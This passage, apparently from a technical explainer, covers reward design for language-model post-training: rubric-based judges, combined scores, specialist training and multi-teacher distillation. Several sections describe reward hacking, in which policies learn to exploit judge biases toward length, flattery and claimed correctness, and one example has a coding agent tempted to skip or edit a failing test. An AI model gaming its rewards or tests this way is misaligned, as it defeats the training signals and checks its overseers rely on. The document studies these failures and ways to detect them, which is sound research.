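This seems to conflict with the 2022 study, in which larger policies over-optimized a given reward model about as much as smaller ones did. The 2022 experiments used far smaller models and a gold standard that was itself a reward model. NVIDIA describes what it saw in practice, without a controlled measurement. A large policy that reasons at length may find ways to exploit the reward model that the 2022 models could not, but neither source tests this.

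In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy is also the judge, so the same network writes answers and scores them. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve both abilities together. The judge can't fall behind the policy, because any gain in reasoning is available to both roles. DeepSeek says the model's own reasoning let it use only a small set of human annotations. It also calls the resulting scores highly robust, but gives no figures to support this.

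### Learning which criteria matter

Someone still has to write the rubrics, and a capable model can choose criteria that sound sensible but don't match what people value. Xu and colleagues addressed this by training the rubric writer along with the judge. Their system, Rubric-ARM, consists of two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other applies it to a pair of answers. After a supervised warm-up, the researchers freeze one model and train the other, then swap. In both phases, the reward is 1 if the judge picks the answer labeled as preferred in the data. Nobody grades the rubric directly, so it counts as good if it leads the judge to that answer.

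Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 across ten measures of judging ability. An untrained Qwen3 8B that did both the rubric writing and the judging averaged 58.9, and an earlier system that learned both only by imitation averaged 70.1. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered Rubric-ARM's average to 72.4, probably because an unreliable judge gives the writer misleading feedback. Using Rubric-ARM as the reward raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's score from 46.8 to 55.4 on a set of instruction-following and chat benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for a rival judge, RM-R1.

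Rubric-ARM did less well on creative and other writing outside its training data, where it agreed with the preferred choice 63.2% of the time. That was the best result among the systems compared, but random guessing would score about 50%. Not all of its training signal came from people, because the warm-up drew partly on UltraFeedback, a dataset that Jiang and colleagues classify as AI feedback.

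In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used human choices to train a model that writes rubrics for grading long reports by systems that search the web. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of reports. Three experts read each pair, and a majority vote decided which report was preferred. The rubric writer earned +1 if a judge model using its rubric scored the preferred report higher, and −1 otherwise. The reward also included smaller terms for valid formatting and a model's opinion of the rubric.

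On held-out pairs, a fixed, human-written rubric for research reports in general picked the preferred report 48.8% of the time, no better than chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each query reached 60.8%, and those from the trained rubric writer, a much smaller Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, reached 65.7%. Human preferences account for most of its advantage over GPT-5. The trained writer reached 61.5% when the only reward was a model's assessment of the rubric, and 64.8% when the reward included human preferences but not that assessment.

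Lv and colleagues then used each kind of rubric to train a research agent. On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions, the agent scored 41.8 before training, 43.4 after training with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 after training with the learned rubrics. The learned rubrics matched experts' choices five percentage points more often than GPT-5's, and the agent trained with them scored nearly six points higher. However, model judges graded the agent's reports, so experts might not see the same improvement.

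### Adding an overall score and a code check

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, tested how much each type of judgement contributes. Their reward, published in May, uses no human comparisons and has three parts:

- **A rubric score, *s<sub>r</sub>*.** GPT-5 writes the rubric before training, and a Qwen model applies it.
- **A global score, *s<sub>g</sub>*.** The same Qwen model rates the whole answer from 0 to 10, without the rubric, and the rating is divided by 10.
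- **A code score, *s<sub>c</sub>*.** Small programs check any explicit limits in the prompt, such as a word count or a forbidden phrase. The score is the share of checks that the answer passes.

For a prompt with at least one such limit, the reward is

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

and for other prompts the code term drops out. Return to the two letters and set α to 1. Both are under 150 words, so both have a code score of 1. If the global judge gives the polite letter 7 and the insulting one 4, their rewards are (0.68 + 1 + 0.7)/3, or 0.79, and (0.71 + 1 + 0.4)/3, or 0.70. The global score has reversed the rubric's verdict.

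Weng and colleagues first measured how well each reward ranked answers on RewardBench v2, a benchmark for reward models. They then used each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with identical prompts and settings. They included Skywork, a conventional scalar reward model, for comparison.

| Reward | Ranking answers (RewardBench v2) | Following instructions after training (IFEval) | Writing after training (WritingBench) |
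|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork | 84.1 | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Global only | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and global | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, global and code | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

How well a reward ranked answers was a poor guide to how useful it was for training. The global score ranked answers better than the rubric did, but training on the rubric produced a model that wrote better. Skywork ranked answers almost as well as the full combination, but the policy trained on it got slightly worse at following instructions. Adding code checks improved ranking by only 0.4 points, but improved instruction following after training by 3.5 points. Part of the gain in instruction following is unsurprising, because IFEval tests the kind of constraints that a program can check.

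The combination also made the reward less dependent on one strong rubric writer. When Weng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with an open Qwen model, the ranking score fell by 2 points with the rubric alone but by only 0.6 with all three parts. They didn't repeat the reinforcement learning with the open model's rubrics, so it's unclear whether the policy's performance would also have dropped only slightly.

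### What judges get wrong

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A policy can learn to exploit the bias, just as it can exploit a verifier's systematic errors. The paper lists biases toward long-windedness, flattery and assurances that the answer is correct. Flattery also appeared in a publicly released model, an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

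A policy that judges itself seems especially likely to miss its own errors. If it has learned a false claim about housing law, it may put the claim in the letter and then mark the letter as accurate. Making the model larger removes some of these errors, but the writer and the judge still share those that remain. However, spotting an error can be easier than avoiding it, and DeepSeek's training directly improves the model's judging. The human annotations can also correct mistakes that the model would always miss alone, though how many they catch depends on what the small set of annotations covers.

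A second judge that isn't used in training can partly check the one that is. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger model from a different family. If the gap between their scores widens, the policy is probably learning to exploit the training judge's biases. A constant bias, such as always scoring half a point too high, doesn't affect this test because it doesn't widen the gap. The test can't detect a shared bias that the policy exploits equally with both judges.

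Bias towards length is harder to fix with a better judge, because the rubric may cause it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong judges to compare a trained model with the model it started from. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

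This happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including a statement, such as a particular fact about blood volume in pregnancy. The longer answers contained more of these statements, so a judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer.

Developers can respond before or during training. Rubric Dropout leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the policy doesn't keep training against the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing faulty rubrics before training, in addition to using methods like Rubric Dropout. A global score like Weng and colleagues' can penalise padding that no criterion mentions, but a judge that favours long answers will also favour them in the global score. In their experiment, adding the global score to the rubric improved the trained policy by only 1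 point on IFEval and 0.5 on WritingBench.

Some judges favour the first answer and others the second, but this is an easier problem to fix. Xu and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, so an answer that wins in only one position earns half the reward.

When people disagree, there may be no single true quality for a judge to recover. In Lv and colleagues' data, two experts agreed on 71.4% of comparisons, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was highest on law and lowest on the arts and daily life. The researchers had deliberately paired reports of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely. Majority voting hides this disagreement, so a rubric that sides with the minority in a two-to-one split loses as much reward as one that contradicts all three experts. Keeping the vote counts would help, because a Bradley–Terry score can represent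 a narrow preference as a small difference.

The learned rubrics, at 65.7% accuracy, may have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest. They treat 71.4%, the rate at which one expert agrees with another, as a practical ceiling, and conclude that ambiguous pairs cause most of their model's remaining errors. But the model has to predict the majority of three experts, which varies less than a single expert's choice. If 83% of experts favoured the better report in every pair, two of them would agree about 72% of the time, while a model that always chose the better report would match the majority 92% of the time.

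### What people still supply

Human comparisons remain the most direct evidence of what people prefer, and developers try to get more use out of each one. Lv and colleagues' dataset required about 17,000 individual judgements. The rubric writer trained on it can produce criteria for new queries without asking the experts again, but it may work less well on topics the experts never saw.

People also decide which principles the AI judges apply. Anthropic publishes its principles in a constitution, and NVIDIA's developers can revise theirs between training rounds. People have to decide, for example, whether a model should give flattering answers, even if comparisons show that users like them.

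In specialised fields, experts can supply the criteria and check that a judge applies them properly. Bansal and colleagues, most of whom work at the investment company Vanguard, asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. They used the explanations to build a rubric with four weighted criteria: keeping the user's intent, keeping names and figures, being specific and being well formed. Before using the judge on a training set of 79,000 questions, they compared its scores with expert labels they had set aside, to check whether it ranked strong rewrites above weak ones. The trained model found relevant passages up to 6% more often than one trained with a sparse reward, though both the rubric and a graded measure of search results contributed to that gain. The questions came from a general public dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would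 perform on Vanguard's own documents.

Less effort goes into auditing the finished model. Weng and colleagues added to their benchmarks a blind comparison by three ordinary users and several model judges. They describe it as a sanity check, too small to support firm conclusions about human preferences, and call for a larger study with expert annotators.

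## Which reward trains which skill

Developers mostly choose a reward for each skill based on whether a program can check the work. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek uses rules and test cases to score tasks that are easy to verify, and a generative reward model with rubrics to score the rest. NVIDIA and Microsoft start from the same division but use more kinds of scorer. The table compares the three developers' choices. Microsoft's come from *MAI-Thinking-1*, its report on a reasoning model trained without imitating other companies' models. "Not named" means that the developer names no scorer for that skill in its account of reinforcement learning, though it may still have trained the skill.

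| Skill | *DeepSeek-V4* | *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (Super only) | *MAI-Thinking-1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rules | Verifiable reward | Model judge with a reference answer | Algebra software or a model judge, with a reference answer |
| Code | Test cases | Tests | Tests, full credit only | Tests |
| Agent tasks | Own specialist, scorer not named | Hidden tests for software, single expert steps for terminal work | Whole tasks in a sandbox, scorer not named | Tests or final database state, plus model judges |
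| Factual answers | Not named | Reward for abstaining, adjusted during training | Same method as Ultra | Model judge of accuracy and confidence |
| Instruction following | Own specialist, scorer not named | Programs or model judges | Not named | Programs and model judges, then a reward model |
| Chat and writing | The policy itself, using rubrics | Generative reward model | Generative reward model | Reward model trained on human choices, plus model judges |
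| Safety | Not named | Program for hidden instructions, otherwise not named | Not named | Model judge that can overrule the other scores |

The labs agree most about which reward to use for mathematics and code, where that choice also limits which problems they can use. Microsoft wanted every mathematics and science problem to have a definite answer. A model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, and a proof is hard to grade without a stronger judge, so Microsoft rewrote both kinds as open questions and dropped those it couldn't convert. NVIDIA instead taught proof-writing by imitation, fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Ultra's reasoning specialist on data that included 82,737 examples of writing and checking proofs.

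Agent training has changed more between models. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained its terminal and conversational tool-use specialists on single steps. It trained the search specialist without a reward, fine-tuning it on example searches that mainly showed how to discard old results before they filled the space available for text. For Nemotron 3.5 Super's agent specialist, NVIDIA ran every task from start to finish, allowing up to two hours per attempt. Microsoft also scores outcomes. After a travel-booking task, for instance, a program can check whether the database contains the right booking. Other graders reward efficient habits, such as making independent tool calls in parallel.

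Microsoft's reward for factual answers has five possible outcomes, rather than the three in the scheme described earlier (right, wrong and abstaining), because its judge also rates how confident the answer sounds. A confident right answer gets the highest reward and a confident wrong one gets the lowest. A hedged right answer gets less than a confident one, which discourages the model from hedging everything. Microsoft doesn't give the five values, although Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments showed that such values can determine whether a model answers at all.

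The three companies differ most in how they reward chat. Microsoft trained its reward model exclusively on human preferences, while DeepSeek's policy judged its own answers and needed only a small set of human judgements. NVIDIA kept its generative reward model for Nemotron 3.5 Super, but the model now compared every answer with a fixed one from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, instead of comparing the policy's answers with one another.

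Microsoft also grades style with separate judges that give 0 for major problems, 1 for minor problems and 2 for none. It found that these coarse scores worked better than finer ones or rubrics written for each prompt because they were harder for the model to exploit. Jiang and colleagues made their scores finer to avoid ties. Both choices make sense because finer scores separate more answers but also reward differences that may only reflect the judge's quirks.

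The Chinese company Moonshot AI had divided rewards similarly for *Kimi K2* (2025). According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), it used verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and logic puzzles. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model judged its own work against rubrics, as DeepSeek-V4 later did.

### Turning several scores into one

A training algorithm needs one reward per attempt, and developers have three main ways to produce it. They can send each prompt to one scorer, add up scores from several scorers, or use one score to determine whether another counts.

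*Routing* sends each prompt to a single scorer. In Nemotron 3.5 Super's main reinforcement-learning run, for example, NVIDIA sent mathematics problems to a verifier and chat prompts to a reward model in the same batch. The verifier and reward model can use different scales because GRPO compares only attempts at the same prompt. Developers balance the skills mainly by adjusting the number of prompts for each. But routing doesn't work for an answer that has to satisfy two scorers, such as a letter that must be both tactful and under 150 words.

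*Weighting* adds the scores, so their scales matter a great deal. Suppose a test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, while a judge rates the clarity of the same answer from 0 to 10. Answer A passes and gets 6 from the judge. Answer B fails and gets 8. B wins on the raw sum, 8 to 7, because a failing answer beats a passing one whenever its clarity rating is more than one point higher. If the judge's scores are divided by 10, no failing answer can beat a passing one, and A wins 1.6 to 0.8.

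*Conditional* rewards avoid this trade-off, and Microsoft uses two kinds. A *gate* gives the minimum reward to any answer that fails the more important check, and only answers that pass receive a quality score. A *lexicographic* reward uses the less important score only when every attempt in the group ties on the more important one.

A third answer, C, which passes the test and gets 9 from the judge, shows how these methods differ:

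| Method | A: passes, 6 | B: fails, 8 | C: passes, 9 | GRPO advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 7 | 8 | 10 | −1.07 |
| Rescaled sum | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | +0.36 |
| Gate | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.27 |
| Lexicographic | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.71 |

Under the raw sum, training would reduce the probability of the correct answer A more strongly than that of the incorrect answer B. The other methods all reward A. The gate still gives C a higher reward than A, whereas the lexicographic reward gives them the same. It uses the judge's scores only when the group is tied, and this group isn't tied because B failed.

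Conditional rewards also have weaknesses. If a gate's check wrongly fails a good answer, that answer gets the lowest reward regardless of its other qualities. If every answer fails, a gate provides no training signal, while a lexicographic reward treats the answers as tied and reinforces the clearest wrong one. Developers can reduce both problems by removing prompts that the model almost never gets right, as Microsoft does.

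Rescaling also doesn't keep the importance of each score constant, because GRPO divides by the spread within each group. If two answers both pass and the judge gives them 6 and 8, their rescaled sums are 1.6 and 1.8 and their advantages are −1 and +1. A pair in which one answer passed and the other failed would get the same advantages. Once a model reliably passes the test, small differences in the judge's scores can therefore affect training as strongly as correctness did before.

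Weighting works well when the extra scores are small. Microsoft uses the same basic formula in all its training runs:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{lang}} - 0.25\,R_{\text{len}}$$

Here *R*<sub>lang</sub> starts at 1 and falls by 0.005 for every non-English word in the model's reasoning, so 200 such words reduce it to zero. Microsoft added this term because training tended to be unstable when the model reasoned in mixed languages. *R*<sub>len</sub> is the length of the response as a share of the maximum, multiplied by the share of attempts at the problem that succeed. A response at half the maximum length loses 0.1 if the model solves the problem 80% of the time, but only 0.0125 if it solves it 10% of the time, so the model can think for longer about hard problems.

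If the task reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a right answer always scores higher under these weights, because it gets at least 0.75 and a wrong one gets at most 0.5. DeepSeek also varies length penalties to train separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort.

For safety, Microsoft found a weighted average insufficient. In an audit of training responses, the reward model gave 87.8% of those that broke the safety policy a score of at least 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Microsoft therefore made policy compliance a gate. For instruction following, it uses the lexicographic method, so general quality counts only when attempts follow the user's constraints equally well. It also uses simple checks to offset the judges' biases. Rubric-based judges tended to encourage longer answers, so Microsoft worked out an acceptable range of lengths for each prompt and penalised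 responses outside it. Simply rewarding brevity could have taught the model to give uselessly short answers.

### One mixed run or many specialists

A developer with suitable rewards still has to decide whether to train the skills together, one after another or in separate copies of the model. Nemotron 3 Super, the predecessor of both NVIDIA models in the table, went through consecutive stages of reinforcement learning. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA instead put all its available environments, from mathematics and software engineering to safety, chat and office work, into one run.

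The mixed run improved the model across many domains but diluted each domain's training signal. Each batch held 8,192 rollouts, 16 for each of 512 prompts. NVIDIA lists about 15 kinds of task, so an even split would have given each about 34 prompts per update. Updates might then improve one skill while barely changing another, and balancing the skills became harder. NVIDIA responded by adding specialists to the mixed run and then merging their skills into the general model.

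A specialist can train on far fewer kinds of problem. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super's reasoning specialist on batches of 256 prompts, each made up of 90% science problems, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming.

Nemotron 3 Ultra's reasoning specialist scored 92.5 on IMOAnswerBench, a test of olympiad math, up from 84.5 for the general model it started from. On Apex Shortlist, another set of hard math problems, the score rose from 68.9 to 85.4. Those gains can't all be credited to a more concentrated reward, because NVIDIA first fine-tuned the specialist on a 40-billion-token mixture, much of it solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

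For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA kept the mixed run and combined verifiable and preference rewards in it from the start. After 120 steps, NVIDIA trained specialists from the resulting model in areas such as agent work and reasoning. These specialists therefore shared more of their training than Ultra's, which were harder to merge because some came from the base model and others from later checkpoints.

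DeepSeek's previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had a stage of reinforcement learning that mixed domains. For V4, DeepSeek trained specialist models separately, first by fine-tuning and then by GRPO, and replaced the mixed stage entirely with distillation from those specialists.

Developers can also divide training by how long a model should think. For *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot ran reinforcement learning in general, agentic and coding domains at several levels of reasoning effort. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* lists three levels (low, high and maximum), which would make nine combinations of domain and effort. Moonshot then distilled the separate policies into one model.

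### Microsoft's route from three models to one

Microsoft gives a more practical reason for using specialists: teams can develop them in parallel. It trained three from the same base model: one for mathematics, science and competitive programming, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. The base model had seen no worked examples of a model reasoning, so reinforcement learning had to develop that skill from scratch.

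All three runs used the same modified form of GRPO, but with different prompts and task rewards. Microsoft generated up to 128 rollouts per problem, eight times as many as NVIDIA. To save compute, it first generated 16 rollouts and continued only if between 5% and 80% succeeded. It then trained on the problem only if the success rate across the full group was between 10% and 80%.

The mathematics and science specialist had the longest training run. Its dataset held more than 5 million problems, 58.5% of them in mathematics, and Microsoft collected another 160,000 programming problems with tests. Reference answers can be wrong, so Microsoft also checked problems that its strongest solving model rarely got right. It showed a judge the model's most common answer and the reference answer, unlabeled and in random order, and dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer.

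The agent specialist needed working software projects, but few of the available ones were usable. Microsoft began with 102 million proposed code changes on GitHub and narrowed them to 4.87 million that were linked to a reported issue. An AI agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of these. Microsoft then kept only the 265,617 (5.5% of the 4.87 million) whose tests could distinguish a fixed program from a broken one and gave the same result each time. It reused some of the rejected environments by generating new problems for them.

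The helpfulness and safety specialist was trained with the widest range of scorers, including the human-preference reward model and the conditional rewards described above. Its training data included prompts written by outside contractors and conversations from Microsoft's consumer Copilot assistant, filtered to remove personal information.

Microsoft then collected responses from all three specialists and used them to fine-tune a single model. The mixture looks quite different depending on whether one counts examples or tokens:

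| Skill | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and coding | 56% | 89% |
| Agent work | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

Long chains of reasoning account for most of the difference. Microsoft found that it had to balance the number of examples and that the small share of tokens did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice.

A final, lighter round of reinforcement learning then improved safety, style and how the model handled harmless requests it had refused. Microsoft based this round on the helpfulness and safety recipe but kept some mathematics, science and coding problems in it and still allowed responses of up to 128,000 tokens. Without these two measures, the model's performance on complex reasoning slowly declined. DeepSeek-R1's training also ended with preference rewards. Using these rewards late lets a developer adjust the model's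 behavior after it has learned harder skills, but the developer then has to protect those skills.

### Rewards that improve other skills

The table at the start of this section shows where each developer applied a reward, which isn't always where the model improved. Microsoft included mathematics, science and competitive-programming tasks in its agent training and found that they stabilised the run and improved both software engineering and tool use. Removing mathematics from an agent's training because agents seldom prove theorems might therefore make the agent worse. Agent tasks, however, neither helped nor harmed performance on single-response mathematics and science problems.

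After fine-tuning, Nemotron 3 Ultra's reasoning specialist was already strong in mathematics, code and the natural sciences, so NVIDIA concentrated its reinforcement learning on subjects such as the humanities and sociology. Surprisingly, the specialist improved significantly in all domains. This may be because the training strengthened habits useful in any subject, such as checking an answer before giving it, but NVIDIA didn't test what caused the improvement.

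Such effects make it difficult to infer from results how closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models. A high score on a coding benchmark could come from training with hidden tests, training on mathematics, imitating a stronger model or a combination of these. Partial disclosures also leave gaps. For example, Anthropic described Claude 4's alignment training as mostly chat data, but that description doesn't include how large this training was compared with training on mathematics, code and agent tasks, or what Anthropic did when a preference score and a test disagreed.

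## Merging specialist models into one

A developer that has trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and chat must then combine them into one model. It could average their parameters, which takes no further training, or fine-tune one model on each domain in turn. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model built from five specialists, warns that both methods often produce a see-saw effect, where the model improves in one domain and gets worse in another.

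Microsoft's student model trained only on text that its specialist teachers had written. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a student that makes a mistake halfway through a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it can't show the student how to recover. *Multi-teacher on-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the answers and the teachers score them.

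### How a teacher scores the student's answer

For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA used the general model from its mixed reinforcement-learning run as the student. Each training step works like this:

1. The student answers 1,024 prompts drawn from all the domains, once each.
2. The training system sends each answer to the specialist teacher for that prompt's domain.
3. The teacher reads the answer and computes how probable it would have made each token at that point. It writes nothing itself.
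4. The update makes a token more probable if the teacher rated it higher than the student did, and less probable if the teacher rated it lower.

The training objective, which the student maximises, is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_{T_i}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the student, π<sub>T<sub>i</sub></sub> is the teacher for domain *i*, λ<sub>i</sub> is that domain's weight, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*, and *s<sub>t</sub>* is the prompt plus everything the student has written so far. At each position, this is the same as minimising the *reverse KL divergence*

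$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{T_i}) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)}{\pi_{T_i}(v \mid s_t)}$$

over every token *v* in the vocabulary. This is the standard reinforcement-learning penalty with the teacher in place of the reference model and no other reward. The sum weights each token by the student's own probability, so the student pays heavily for tokens the teacher considers unlikely and much less for neglecting something the teacher would have written.

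In practice, each token gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{T_i}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose a coding agent's test has just failed, and the student's next two tokens are "Now" and "skip":

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Now" | 0.20 | 0.60 | ln(0.60/0.20) = +1.10 |
| "skip" | 0.50 | 0.05 | ln(0.05/0.50) = −2.30 |

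Training reinforces "Now" and discourages "skip", whereas basic GRPO would have given both tokens the same advantage. Distillation also needs only one answer per prompt, because it doesn't compare answers within a group. NVIDIA tried several answers and found no benefit.

Some developers leave task rewards out of this stage. *Motif 3* (2026) describes merging seven specialists with task grading switched off so that verifier rewards would not affect training. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean company Upstage merged twelve specialists the same way, and argue in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* that this leaves no opening for reward hacking. That applies only to the merging stage, because the student can still learn reward hacking from a specialist that already does it.

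### What Nemotron 3 Ultra recovered

NVIDIA measures success by how much of the gap between student and teacher the merger closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{start}}{\text{teacher} - \text{start}}$$

On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, the merged model closed 5.9 of the 6.7 points between student and teacher, a recovery of 88.1%.

| Benchmark | Start | Final | Teacher | Recovery |
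|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 172.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88.1% |
| GDPVal (office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86.4% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67.0% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32.0% |
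| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 16.9% |

A recovery above 100% means that the student scored higher than its teacher. On Terminal Bench, the student did much better than the terminal teacher on data-science tasks, and NVIDIA thinks it may have learned how to do them from the office-work teacher. But a small gap can make recovery look impressive. On Multi-Challenge, a test of long conversations, recovery was 116.7%, although the student beat its teacher by only half a point.

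These scores follow two rounds of merging. After the first, NVIDIA trained some new teachers from the merged model, reused the earlier ones and distilled them all again. Most scores rose or held steady in the second round, but LiveCodeBench fell from 90.0 to 89.0, which cut its recovery from 52% to 32%. That drop may be noise, since NVIDIA treats differences of up to a point that way in its comparison of reasoning models.

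### When the student never writes what the teacher knows

Recovery on Humanity's Last Exam was low because a teacher can only score what the student writes. If the student uses the approach a question needs in only one of 10,000 attempts, the teacher will almost never get to reinforce it. NVIDIA's reasoning teacher had learned from a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. In command-line work and web research, by contrast, the teacher was often better because it chose better among actions the student already tried.

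The student's answers can also be so unlike the teacher's that the teacher's probabilities become unreliable. NVIDIA had this problem because it developed many teachers in parallel, each with its own fine-tuning data. It added a warm-up, a very light round of fine-tuning on examples from the teachers' training data. The warm-up raised the merged model's score from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPVal and from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp. The score on Humanity's Last Exam barely changed, from 26.3 to 26.7, which suggests that a brief warm-up couldn't supply the missing reasoning.

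NVIDIA doesn't report scores after the warm-up alone, so some of the gain may come directly from imitation. However, *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) found that in smaller Qwen and Llama models, a warm-up on the teacher's text barely changed accuracy on unseen problems but allowed on-policy distillation to produce substantial gains afterwards. Without enough warm-up, a student could match its teacher more closely token by token while drifting into lines of reasoning it couldn't finish.

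How developers train the teachers also affects how well the students perform. In *TRAIN4MERGE*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers from one 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, some by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning. On smartphone tasks, the supervised fine-tuning teachers succeeded 22.8% of the time and their students 19.9%, while the reinforcement-learning teachers succeeded 23.4% of the time and their students 24.2%. The reinforcement-learning teachers' parameters had moved less from the shared starting point, which may have made these teachers easier for students to learn from.

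Merging three domains gave an overall recovery of 138% with the reinforcement-learning teachers and 85% with the fine-tuned ones. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the target was higher with the fine-tuned teachers. The two merged students' average scores were only about one point apart (60.0 and 59.0).

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, likewise found that a student came close to a teacher of the same origin even in languages and domains outside the training material, whereas students of unrelated teachers mostly learned the material itself. This supports NVIDIA's later decision to branch the specialists for Nemotron 3.5 Super from the student's checkpoint. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) brings the models closer in another way: it averages the specialists' parameters, then starts distillation from the averaged model.

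Training on the student's own text may not always be necessary. In the multi-teacher experiments in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), carefully tuned training on teacher-written text recovered the specialists' skills about as well. The paper also cites agent studies in which training on teacher-written text worked for single tasks but did worse when researchers combined them, so the choice of text probably matters more for agents.

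### Why Nemotron 3.5 Super needed two stages

With several teachers, a developer also has to decide how much of the training each one gets. In the first stage for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA divided Super's prompts as follows:

| Teacher | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Agent work | 35% | – |
| Reasoning | 25% | – |
| Alignment (chat and human preferences) | 20% | 30% |
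| Vision tools | 15% | 20% |
| Vision reasoning | – | 20% |
| Video | – | 20% |
| Frozen copy of the student | 5% | 10% |

The frozen copy is the student as it stood at the start of the stage, and it is the teacher for prompts that no specialist covers. At first, it gives every token the same probability as the student does, so all the advantages are zero. If training on other domains changes the student's answers to these prompts, training against the copy moves them back toward the original answers.

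NVIDIA needed a second stage because skills improved at different speeds. Some benchmarks peaked within a few steps and then declined, while chat and vision were still improving slowly. NVIDIA therefore gave most of the first stage to the skills that improved quickly and stopped after 30 steps, or about 15,000 answers. In the second stage, it stopped using the agent and reasoning teachers and sent their prompts to a frozen copy of the first-stage model instead. The student could then keep those skills while learning from the other teachers for another 40 steps.

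NVIDIA also reduced the corrections in the second stage by replacing each teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% current student. In the earlier example, the target probability for "skip" becomes 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.50, or 0.41, and its advantage shrinks from −2.30 to −0.20. No token can get an advantage below ln 0.8, or about −0.22, however low the teacher's probability for it. NVIDIA says this stabilises training but gives no scores from before and after each stage.

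### One token or the whole vocabulary

Developers differ in how much of the teacher's prediction they use. NVIDIA compares only the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to the token the student wrote. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek compares their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because it found that using only the student's token gives noisy updates and often makes training unstable.

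The failed test shows where the noise comes from. Suppose the student's options after "Now" were to skip the test, edit the test or read the error message:

| Next token | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| "skip" | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| "edit" | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| "read" | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If the student writes "skip", the single-token update makes "skip" less likely but doesn't indicate which alternative is better. As Song and Zheng explain, this raises the scores of the other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. Nearly all of the increase therefore goes to "edit", which the teacher rates just as low. A full-vocabulary update raises "read" and lowers both of the others. Over many samples the errors cancel out, and if both methods use reverse KL on fresh answers, they update the student in the same direction on average.

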